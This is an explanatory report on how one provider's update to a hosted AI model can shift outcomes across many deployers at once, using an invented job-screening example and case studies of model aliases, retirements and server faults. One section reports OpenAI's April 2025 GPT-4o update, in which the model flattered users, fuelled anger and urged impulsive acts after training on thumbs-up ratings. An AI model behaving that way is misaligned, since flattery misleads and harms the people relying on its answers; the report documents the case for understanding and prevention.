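# Correlated errors in widely deployed AI software: how one model update can change outcomes across many organisations at once

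## What does it mean for many organisations to run on one AI model?

An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a question or a document, and computes an output using numbers learned in training. Few organisations now build one from scratch. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a long drift towards outsourcing that sped up after 2022, when general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini gave businesses something they could adapt to their own work without paying for the training. A hospital's note-taking app and a bank's document reader may both send text to the same model, on computers that neither the hospital nor the bank owns. The paper presents this division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry, since it lowers costs and lets firms specialise. It also means that when the company running the model changes it,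 the change can reach every organisation that depends on it at about the same time.

Estimates of how widely organisations use AI depend on whether one counts firms or jobs. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in at least one business function in early May 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), reports from a November 2025 survey of executives that about 54% of the labour force works at firms that use large language models, the kind of AI model that reads and writes text. The second figure is higher mostly because it weights firms by how many people they employ. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs, and they are the heaviest adopters. The jobs figure is probably the better guide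 to the effects of a change to a model, though Allen treats it as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with ten or more staff used large language models in June 2026, and that businesses most often get their AI through external software, either free or purchased. These figures don't show how many organisations share a particular model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, but private deals don't appear in those documents.

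### The path of one request

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which twenty employers screen job applicants with software from different suppliers. The products have different names and interfaces, but they all call the same model.

An applicant who uploads a CV to the careers page of one of these employers controls only what is in the CV. The employer chose the product, lists what the job requires, and decides what to do with the scores it receives. This makes the employer a *deployer*, an organisation that builds a model into its product or its own work.

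The CV then goes to the software supplier, which is also a deployer because it has built the model into the product it sells. Its software combines the CV with the job requirements and adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions sent with every request. Here, the system prompt might tell the model to score each applicant from 0 to 100 and reply in a fixed format. In many products, the model's provider writes these instructions and the user never sees them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes the system prompt as an input to the model rather than part of it, but notes that it can greatly influence the result. The supplier can reword its system prompt at any time, and the change will apply to all of its customers.

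An employer may not know every company behind its hiring software. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that relies on three upstream components: one reads characters from scanned pages, a second extracts the relevant text, and a third predicts the candidate's quality. Each could come from a different company. A company typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but seldom the whole chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who does what in these supply chains, likewise describes users of AI services, paying or not, as having limited knowledge of what happens upstream.

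The supplier's software sends the request through an *API*, the interface through which a deployer's software passes requests to a model and receives answers. The request specifies the model, either as one fixed version or under a general name that the provider can later point at a newer version. It may arrive first at a *host*, a company such as AWS Bedrock or Together AI that serves models on its own computers, often models that others developed. A host can change the software that runs the model. It can also store the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing, a step known as *quantisation*, which can alter some answers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored seven hosts on what they disclose and found the main gaps in what they report about changes the host makes to a model before serving it and changes made further upstream.

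The last part is the model itself, which comes from a *provider*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that develops a model and serves it to others. The model is essentially a set of *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on when developers should release their weights to the public, describes weights as capturing what the model has learned. Weights usually stay fixed once a model is in service, so an update to them generally means that the provider has replaced them with a different set under the same model name.

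The provider can change much of an AI system without changing the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Abraham and Bucknall list the parts of such a system that a provider can alter after release, including its system prompts, the filters that block harmful content, the rules that route a request to one model or another, and the amount of computing used for each answer. Changing any of these can change the output that the screening product receives.

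The model's text then passes through any filters the provider or host applies and reaches the supplier, whose software turns it into a score. The recruiter sees "64" and cannot tell from that number which weights, instructions or filters produced it.

How far a change spreads depends on where along this path somebody makes it. An employer that changes its job requirements affects its own applicants. A supplier's new system prompt reaches that supplier's customers, and a host's new software reaches everyone who gets the model through that host. When the provider replaces the weights wherever the model is served, all twenty employers get the new ones, including those that have never heard of the provider. Cen and colleagues describe this as a network in which an organisation's behaviour affects all its descendants, meaning everyone reachable by following the links downstream. The path is less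 simple in practice because one firm often has several roles. Google, for example, develops models, sells them through its own cloud and builds them into its own products.

European law uses two of these words differently. In the EU AI Act's definitions, listed in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" can be any body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The supplier of the screening software would be a "downstream provider", and the employer using it would be the deployer. Here "provider" means only the company behind the model.

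### Outage, shared error and synchronous change

Three things can go wrong for all twenty employers together, and people often talk about them as if they were one.

In an *outage*, the model stops responding. Every screening product that uses it shows an error message or keeps loading, recruiters call their suppliers, and the suppliers can see that their requests are failing. Applications pile up, which disrupts hiring, but recruiters and suppliers know about the problem and no applicant receives a wrong score.

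In a *shared error*, the model responds but makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose it has never properly learned what a certain foreign nursing certificate is worth, and marks down everyone who holds one. A nurse with that certificate who applies to several of the twenty employers gets a low score from each. The fault may have been there since the first supplier connected its product, in which case no later change introduced it.

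In a *synchronous change*, one update shifts the answers everywhere on the same date. Suppose each employer receives 100 applications a week and interviews the 30 people with the highest scores. One Tuesday the provider updates the model, and the new version counts gaps in employment more heavily. Each employer still interviews 30 people, so the number on recruiters' weekly reports doesn't change, but six of those people have replaced applicants who would have made the list a week earlier. Across the twenty employers, 120 interviews a week go to different people.

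The new ranking could be better than the old one. Synchronous changes share a date and a cause but need not make results wrong, so an update may introduce a shared error, correct one, or do neither. In each case, the employers' checks from before the update, including any on whether the product treated groups of applicants fairly, were done on a different version and may not hold for the new one.

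The synchronous change is the hardest of the three to notice. The service stays up, so outage alarms don't go off. The model still returns scores between 0 and 100 with sensible-looking reasons, and recruiters have no old score for a new applicant to compare with the new one. A shared error stays the same over time, so a complaint in March and a test in June will reveal the same fault, but after an update, last month's test results apply to a version that may no longer be running.

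A language model can also give different responses to the same prompt on different runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy*. They add that a model can hold or improve its overall score while getting worse at a particular task. In a small trial, they gave 25 programming prompts to several versions of Anthropic's Claude, with three to five runs of each. One database function passed all its tests on one day and failed a test the next, under the same model name. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure. That may be right, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain it, and the provider's customers would have had no better way to tell which it was.

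A change spread across twenty employers is also hard to trace, because each employer sees only its own applicants. If one notices a drift in its shortlists, it will look first at its own job advert, the season or the supplier. Only someone who compared results across all twenty would see that the shortlists all changed on the same Tuesday, and nobody in the example is responsible for doing that.

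Many organisations could not identify which of their systems had been exposed. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) cites a 2026 benchmark in which fewer than half of 26 systemically important banks kept a central, tool-based inventory of their AI. These banks are large and closely supervised, so a typical employer buying recruitment software probably does no better.

### How this differs from an ordinary software library

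Organisations shared software long before they shared AI models. Programmers rarely write all their code themselves; they copy in *libraries*, ready-made code for common jobs. Soto Valero recalls that in December 2021 a critical flaw was found in Log4j, a small Java library used almost everywhere. Companies and banks rushed to find out where they had it. Those with an inventory knew within hours, while the others had to search their code.

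The Log4j flaw was a shared error on a very large scale, but organisations repaired it at different times. Each had its own copy of the library, which behaved as before until someone there installed a new one. They could test the new version first and go back to the old one if it broke something. Chishti and colleagues describe this as normal practice in software, where changes to a dependency carry a version number and users test and explicitly adopt them. The provider of a hosted model, however, can change the weights, the safety rules or the serving infrastructure while the deployer keeps sending requests to the same address.

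Under the older arrangement, an organisation that never upgrades its software keeps the flaw. A provider that finds a fault in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once. The same kind of update that changed the shortlists of twenty employers on one Tuesday could also correct the error that left the nurse's certificate unrecognised.

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that other online services changed while people were using them before language models did, but argue that such services typically publish versions and work under service agreements. The provider of a language model supplies no specification of the model's behaviour that a deployer could test against. A deployer can tell that a map service is broken if it returns the wrong street, but has no written standard for what score a given CV should get.

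An unwelcome change is also harder to undo. A user of a library can reinstall the old version, but Hopkins and colleagues observe that a downstream organisation may be unable to reverse an upstream change. They formally define control as "dispersed" when some upstream change exists that no adjustment to the organisation's own component could cancel out. In the hiring example, a supplier might add an instruction to ignore gaps in employment, which could bring back some of the six lost applicants at each employer but push out others who had been on both lists. If no wording restores the old behaviour, the supplier must accept the new behaviour or find another model.

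If the provider has published a model's weights, a deployer can regain something like the position of a software library user by downloading them and running the model on its own machines. The weights then stay the same until the deployer replaces them. Abraham and Bucknall excluded models released only as downloadable weights from their study because silent updates, which nobody publicly ties to a named version and date, are a feature of hosted models. A supplier that calls the same open model through a host lacks the protection of a downloaded copy, because the host runs the model.

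## How does one change reach thousands of products at once?

The supplier of a screening product can leave the code that calls a model unchanged for a year. During that year, the provider or host may change the system behind those calls in several ways.

Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three layers. The *model layer* is the weights, which a provider can alter through further training, quantisation, or distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The *system layer* is the software around the weights, such as system prompts and filters. The *surface layer* is the product or interface people use to reach the model. A provider may run one version in its chatbot and another behind its API, or swap models partway through a conversation.

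A provider can change the model behind its API without changing its own app, so testing the app by hand can mislead people about products built on the API. On 31 July 2026 the Chinese provider DeepSeek replaced the model behind the API name deepseek-v4-flash but left its app and website unchanged, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log*. A recruiter who pasted a few CVs into the app that evening would have learned little about how a screening product that used the API now behaved.

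### What can change behind the same code

New weights usually arrive through an *alias*, a stable name that the provider can point to a newer version. Each fixed version, called a *snapshot*, has its own identifier, often with a date in it. Once the provider points the alias at a new snapshot, the next request from every deployer using that alias goes to the new weights, without anyone installing anything. OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias that follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions behind it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products, but deployers can build on this one.

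A provider can also rewrite its own system prompt, which requires no retraining. A new sentence telling the model to be more encouraging could raise the scores of weak applicants in every screening product that uses the model at once. Because outsiders can't read these prompts, it is hard to know how often this happens to API customers, and Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure them.

If the provider tightens its *safety classifiers*, the filters for harmful content, a demolition engineer's CV that used to get a score might now get a refusal. A *router* might send simple questions to a small, cheap model and the rest to a large one. If the provider changes which questions count as simple, some CVs that used to go to the large model now go to the small one, even though neither model's weights have changed. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample reports in its API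 responses which route a request took.

Many current models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, and a setting called *reasoning effort* controls how much of this they do. A deployer that leaves the setting blank gets the default. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it changed the default to medium, according to its *Changelog*. A supplier that moved to GPT-5.5 without choosing a level got a new default along with the new weights. This is one of the few ways a change can spread that a deployer can prevent by itself, by stating the level in every request.

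Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarser scale. In a four-bit format called MXFP4, blocks of 32 weights share a scale factor, and each weight is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. A weight of 2.4 becomes 2 and a weight of 2.6 becomes 3, which slightly changes the model's calculations.

Identical weights can give different results too. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and different chips and programs add in different orders. A language model writes by repeatedly ranking possible next pieces of text and choosing one. If "64" and "61" are almost tied as an applicant's score, a difference in the fifth decimal place could put "61" first. Three points make no difference to most applicants, but they could keep the person ranked 30th from getting an interview.

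Providers change this machinery often, usually for good reasons. In February 2026 OpenAI reworked the software that runs GPT-5.2 to make it answer about 40% faster, and said the weights had not changed. In September it found a bug in how it prepared images, which had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding them. OpenAI fixed the bug three days after releasing the two models, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A supplier that submits scanned CVs as images would have had good reason to do so. After a similar but smaller fix to GPT-5.4 in March, OpenAI had told customers they didn't need to do anything.

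### Ten models under one name

The name deepseek-chat is the best-documented example of an alias whose underlying model kept changing. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases under that name in nineteen months, and DeepSeek gives the date of each.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Follows instructions better; 85% of its JSON output readable by software, up from 78% |
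| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on a mathematics test up from 55% to 71% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Chat model merged with a separate coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better at mathematics, coding and summarising web pages |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New generation of model; interface unchanged |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | New writing style; more accurate when calling other software |
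| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model now serves both the chat name and the reasoning name |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Mixes Chinese and English less; fewer stray characters |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No change in behaviour listed |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No change in behaviour listed |

The gaps between releases ranged from 7 to 150 days. If a supplier had finished a month of testing on 21 September 2025, the model it tested would have been replaced by DeepSeek the next day, and that replacement would have been superseded a week later. Anyone who applied for jobs through products built on deepseek-chat in both the spring of 2024 and the winter of 2025 used several generations of model under the same name.

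Most of the reported changes are improvements, and there's little reason to doubt that the models got better on average. A supplier still has to check whether they got better at the task it uses them for. It would have welcomed the first change in the table, because many products are built to read answers in JSON, a structured format, and a reply the software can't read means a lost score. The new writing style of March 2025 is harder to judge. If a model starts writing "a strong 64 out of 100" instead of "64", the answer may be more pleasant to read but break code that expects a number.

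Among other changes, DeepSeek's Terminus release reduced two problems that users had complained about, stray characters and answers that mixed two languages. Deployers who used the model's alias got these fixes without changing their own software. They may also have got the problems that way, if an earlier release introduced them.

Some deployers heard about a switch only after it had happened. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an email to developers dated 22 August, announced that the API "has been fully upgraded" to V3.1. The date in the change log is a day earlier.

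In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at another new model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. The newer names look more specific, but DeepSeek has changed the models behind them too. On 31 July it switched deepseek-v4-flash from a preview to the official release, which had the same architecture and size but had gone through the last stage of training again. On 10 September it retired that model and "temporarily" sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash for compatibility. Deployers who kept using the name because they thought "v4" meant a fixed version therefore got two new models in six weeks.

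### What pinning fixes and what it leaves open

*Pinning* means requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias. OpenAI warns developers to expect different behaviour between snapshots, and recommends that they pin a version and run their own tests. A supplier that pins can delay the switch to a new snapshot, and can first test it on old CVs to see who drops off the shortlist before any employer is affected.

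The benefit grows if many suppliers upgrade only after finishing their own tests. If the suppliers to the twenty employers all do this, a bad snapshot reaches the employers over weeks or months, and the first supplier to notice a problem can warn the others. If they all use the alias instead, the bad snapshot reaches all twenty employers on the same day.

Whether a model name is an alias or a fixed snapshot depends on the provider, and the rules have changed recently. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each full identifier, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and offered the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the newest dated version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from Claude 4.6 on, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, and any newer version will get a new identifier. Because the new names look like the old aliases,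 developers could easily mistake them for aliases, which Anthropic describes as a common misconception.

OpenAI has also moved away from dated names, but with less explanation. Its list of accepted names pairs gpt-5.5 with the dated gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but gives no dates for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. A name that OpenAI lists under the heading "Snapshots" can still change. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version of a model, yet the only name it lists there is chat-latest, which OpenAI updates every month or two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has the same heading and description above the single name gpt-6-astra, which suggests that this name is fixed but doesn't prove it. The plain name gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

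Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's cloud documentation, which says that the auto-updated alias for its Gemini models "always points to the latest stable model". A deployer that wants a fixed version has to avoid that alias. Abraham and Bucknall also found that all nine providers in their sample offer model names that include a version or date, but only five document a name that a deployer can pin, and only two publish a list of which model each alias currently points to.

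Soto Valero points out that a deployer can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each identifier, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each next word can still change, occasionally producing what it calls minor differences in behaviour. "Minor" is the provider's judgement, and a difference that is minor across millions of conversations may not be minor for one supplier's shortlist. If a customer notices odd behaviour under a previously stable name, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

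At least one host, Replicate, goes further and identifies each version by a *content hash*, a long code computed from the files that changes if even one bit of a file changes. A deployer that records the code can check later that it is still getting the same files. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample, and take Replicate as evidence that the obstacle elsewhere isn't technical. That seems fair for the files, though a hash cannot show which chips ran them.

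### When a pinned snapshot retires

Pinning also works only until the provider retires the snapshot, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the main reason for retiring old models is to free capacity for new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027.

Once a model is shut down, a deployer that pinned a version may be no better off than one that didn't. OpenAI will shut down the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on the same day, 11 December 2026. *Fine-tuned* versions, which deployers have given extra training on their own examples, end with the model they are built on, so a supplier that spent months teaching a model to read nursing CVs has to start again on another one. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep an old model running by arranging dedicated capacity through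 its sales team, but a small supplier probably couldn't.

Retiring a model forces an update that deployers can delay but cannot refuse. This is less abrupt than a change to a moving alias, because providers announce the date in advance and deployers can switch on any day before it. Those who plan ahead switch at different times over weeks or months, while those who leave it late all switch at the deadline. The list of models being retired can also be confusing. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the 2026 shutdowns, a developer pointed out that the list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot it pointed to.

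If a deployer misses Anthropic's deadline, it gets an error message and its product breaks, so somebody will notice. DeepSeek's redirection of deepseek-v4-flash kept products running. The host Groq does the same by automatically moving requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, Abraham and Bucknall report. Redirection is better for a shop's chatbot, which would otherwise stop working. For the hiring software, I think redirection is worse than an outage, because applicants would get scores from a model that nobody at the supplier had tested.

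Retiring models can also move deployers that used different models onto the same one. On 14 January 2027 OpenAI plans to shut down two snapshots of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. It recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for all five. The five snapshots presumably don't make all the same mistakes, but deployers that follow the recommendation would all be using one model. They can choose another model or provider, but the recommended replacement is the easy choice.

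### The same model at different hosts

Cloud hosts set their own dates for retiring models, which can be later than the developer's. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but the model was due to stay on AWS Bedrock until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall found a longer gap for command-r-03-2024, which the Canadian provider Cohere retired in September 2025 but AWS planned to keep on Bedrock until August 2026.

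Even buying through the same cloud company doesn't guarantee the same retirement date. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, a service on Amazon's cloud, and its own retirement dates apply there. Amazon runs Bedrock and sets the dates for it. Two suppliers could both truthfully tell an employer that they use Claude on AWS and still lose the same model months apart. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch on its Azure cloud and limits the model to existing customers after 12 months. DigitalOcean, a smaller host, may adjust its standard timetable to fit the schedules of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

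New versions also spread unevenly. When DeepSeek switched V4-Flash to its official release on 31 July 2026, Tencent Cloud (2026) released a "vendor direct" version at the same time, but its other version had a separate upgrade schedule. Google lists DeepSeek's models by version. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives that model its own identifier, available from 10 December 2025, and Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 under its dated name. On DeepSeek's own API, customers reach that last model through deepseek-flash, a name that moves from version to version, so a deployer that wanted a more specific name could get one from Google, a competitor.

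In the hiring example, an update from the provider might therefore reach twelve of the twenty employers in April and the other eight in September. Until September, the eight serve as an accidental comparison group. If shortlists shift at the twelve but not at the eight, anyone who can see both groups has reason to suspect the update.

Using different hosts does less to prevent a shared error. Anthropic told customers in 2025 that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. If a snapshot undervalues the nurse's foreign certificate, it does so on Bedrock as well as on Anthropic's own API. The software and settings around the weights do differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so Azure might block a CV that OpenAI's API would process. The host Together AI says it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in the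 four-bit format described above, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Abraham and Bucknall point out that deployers can request the same model by name and get different behaviour.

When a host updates the software that runs its models, the change can also affect customers of several providers on the same day, including suppliers that chose different models to avoid depending on one company.

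### The supplier in the middle

An employer in the example never chose a model, so it has no version to pin. Its supplier chooses the model and can change it at any time. Some suppliers present this as a benefit. eCourtDate, which offers a chatbot API, advises customers to keep using one of its stable aliases and let eCourtDate change the model behind it when necessary. Customers then don't have to handle model retirements, but they have no say over when their chatbot changes. Even if eCourtDate pinned every model it used, it could still switch an alias from one pinned model to another.

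Customers of the company Make build automated workflows and select the AI model themselves. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date, and named replacements. These customers would have noticed when their workflows stopped, whereas a recruiter looking at a score has no model setting to check and would see no error.

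Price cuts, like model retirements, can lead suppliers to switch. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. A cut that large gives every supplier with a similar product the same reason to try the model in the same month, even though no provider is forcing them to.

Suppose the supplier in the hiring example has done everything right. It pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 30 September it received Anthropic's email about the model's retirement. It tested the replacement on a few hundred old CVs and switched in the first week of November. Anthropic sends those emails to its own customers, and the employer isn't one of them. The supplier regards the switch as routine maintenance and leaves it out of its newsletter, so the recruiter never hears about it.

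## What happened when providers changed models already in use?

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained how changes to models already in use went wrong. In May 2025 OpenAI described an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people. In September 2025 Anthropic described three faults in its servers, and in April 2026 it described three changes to its programming assistant. OpenAI also withdrew some older models in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, and accounts conflict about who lost access to them.

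### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version agreed with people far too readily, a behaviour researchers call *sycophancy*. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

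The fault was in the model's weights. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

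An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do harm. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins by 8 to 6. If the thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9, so training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI believes something similar happened with its update, which also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

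OpenAI tested the new version before releasing it, and it scored well on standard sets of questions. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. That result was less reassuring than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they meant its tone and did not identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

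Users had little warning. In its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April, OpenAI listed better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". It later said it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Complaints came within days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded by 26 April that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering. Staff were also watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. They took three days to recognise the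 fault and about two more to remove it. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested at the time that a prompt could not fully undo the change because training had built the habit into the model's weights.

The flattering model probably also reached other companies' products through OpenAI's API, though this is less clear. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced an API alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, and promised that it would point to whichever GPT-4o model ChatGPT was using. If OpenAI kept that promise, every product built on the alias got the new model in April and lost it the following week. The Decoder reported during the rollout that the alias still worked this way. OpenAI's API changelog has no entry for the April update, but this is weak evidence that the alias stayed the same, because the changelog also omits the 27 March update, and OpenAI confirmed elsewhere that the alias received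 that one. Customers who had pinned a dated snapshot should have stayed on the old model.

The effect on a screening product that used the alias would have depended on how employers used its scores. If the change raised every applicant's score by the same amount, an employer that interviews its top 30 applicants would have interviewed the same 30, while one that interviews everyone who scores above 70 would have had a longer list.

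### Anthropic's three server faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a month of complaints about Claude to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. The model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three families of chips.

The longest-lasting was a routing fault. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8%, to servers set up for a forthcoming *context window* of a million tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and the context window is how many it can take in at once.) On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between machines, which raised the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so someone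 whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have follow-up messages sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

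The sampling fault was in the step where software picks the next token at random from those the model gives the highest probabilities. Finding these tokens across many chips takes time, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method on its TPUs. That method should have made mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, which hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made it drop the most likely token. Suppose a screening model gives "64" a probability of 90%, "61" 6% and "58" 4%. If the software drops "64", the applicant gets 61 or 58 instead.

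Anthropic exposed this bug by fixing another one. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and so gave different results for which token was most probable. In late August they fixed that and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler bug. Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on which operations ran just before it and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

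Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Its standard tests showed no clear drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine traffic change made that day.

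Repairs took longer on some platforms than others. Anthropic reversed the TPU misconfiguration on 2 September. On 4 September it deployed the routing fix and withdrew the faulty sampling code from Haiku 3.5. It withdrew that code from Opus 3 on 12 September. The routing fix reached the rest of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex by 16 September, 42 days after the fault began. Anthropic was still rolling it out to Bedrock when it published the postmortem.

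Customers learned the size of the problem late. In a notice on 9 September, Anthropic said that the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that the impact had grown from 29 August (reproduced in Simon Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). On 12 September, the company was still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). It gave the 16% figure in its postmortem on 17 September, 43 days after the fault started.

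This case affected other organisations' software. Even deployers that had pinned Sonnet 4 had some requests sent to the wrong servers. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex. The TPU misconfiguration and the sampling fault did not affect either host.

If the suppliers of the twenty employers had all used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API, about 16 of their 2,000 applications a week would have gone to the wrong servers at the August rate of 0.8%. That is less than one per employer, and no recruiter would have spotted it. In the worst hour, an employer scoring a batch of 100 CVs would have had about 16 misrouted. Anthropic does not say how much worse the answers from those servers were, so it is impossible to work out how many scores would have changed. The errors would also have fallen more or less at random, so a nurse with a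 bad score from one employer would most likely have got a normal one from the next, unlike the nurse whose certificate the model always undervalues.

### Who lost the older models when GPT-5 launched?

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, copied the list from that day's release notes. Each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5. ChatGPT moved old conversations to the nearest new equivalent, so a chat that had used o3 would open in GPT-5 Thinking. The entry for that day in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* now introduces GPT-5 without listing the retired models.

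Six days later, Docker's *The GPT-5 Launch Broke the AI Internet* (2025) gave a more alarming account. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, claimed that OpenAI had "killed off a bunch of older APIs" and that many apps had failed overnight. If that were right, one provider would have broken many organisations' products in a day. However, Docker named no app or model, and it recommended running local models in containers, a remedy close to its own business.

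OpenAI's records don't support the claim. *Deprecations*, which OpenAI describes as a list of all its API retirements, has no entry for the GPT-5 launch. The nearest earlier announcements were two on 10 June, each for one audio preview model. The next came later in August and gave customers a year's notice of the Assistants API's retirement. OpenAI scheduled the API shutdown of o4-mini and the oldest GPT-4o snapshot for 23 October 2026, and of o3 for 11 December 2026. API customers therefore kept those models for more than 14 months after ChatGPT users first lost them. Willison also reported at the time that the API still offered the old models.

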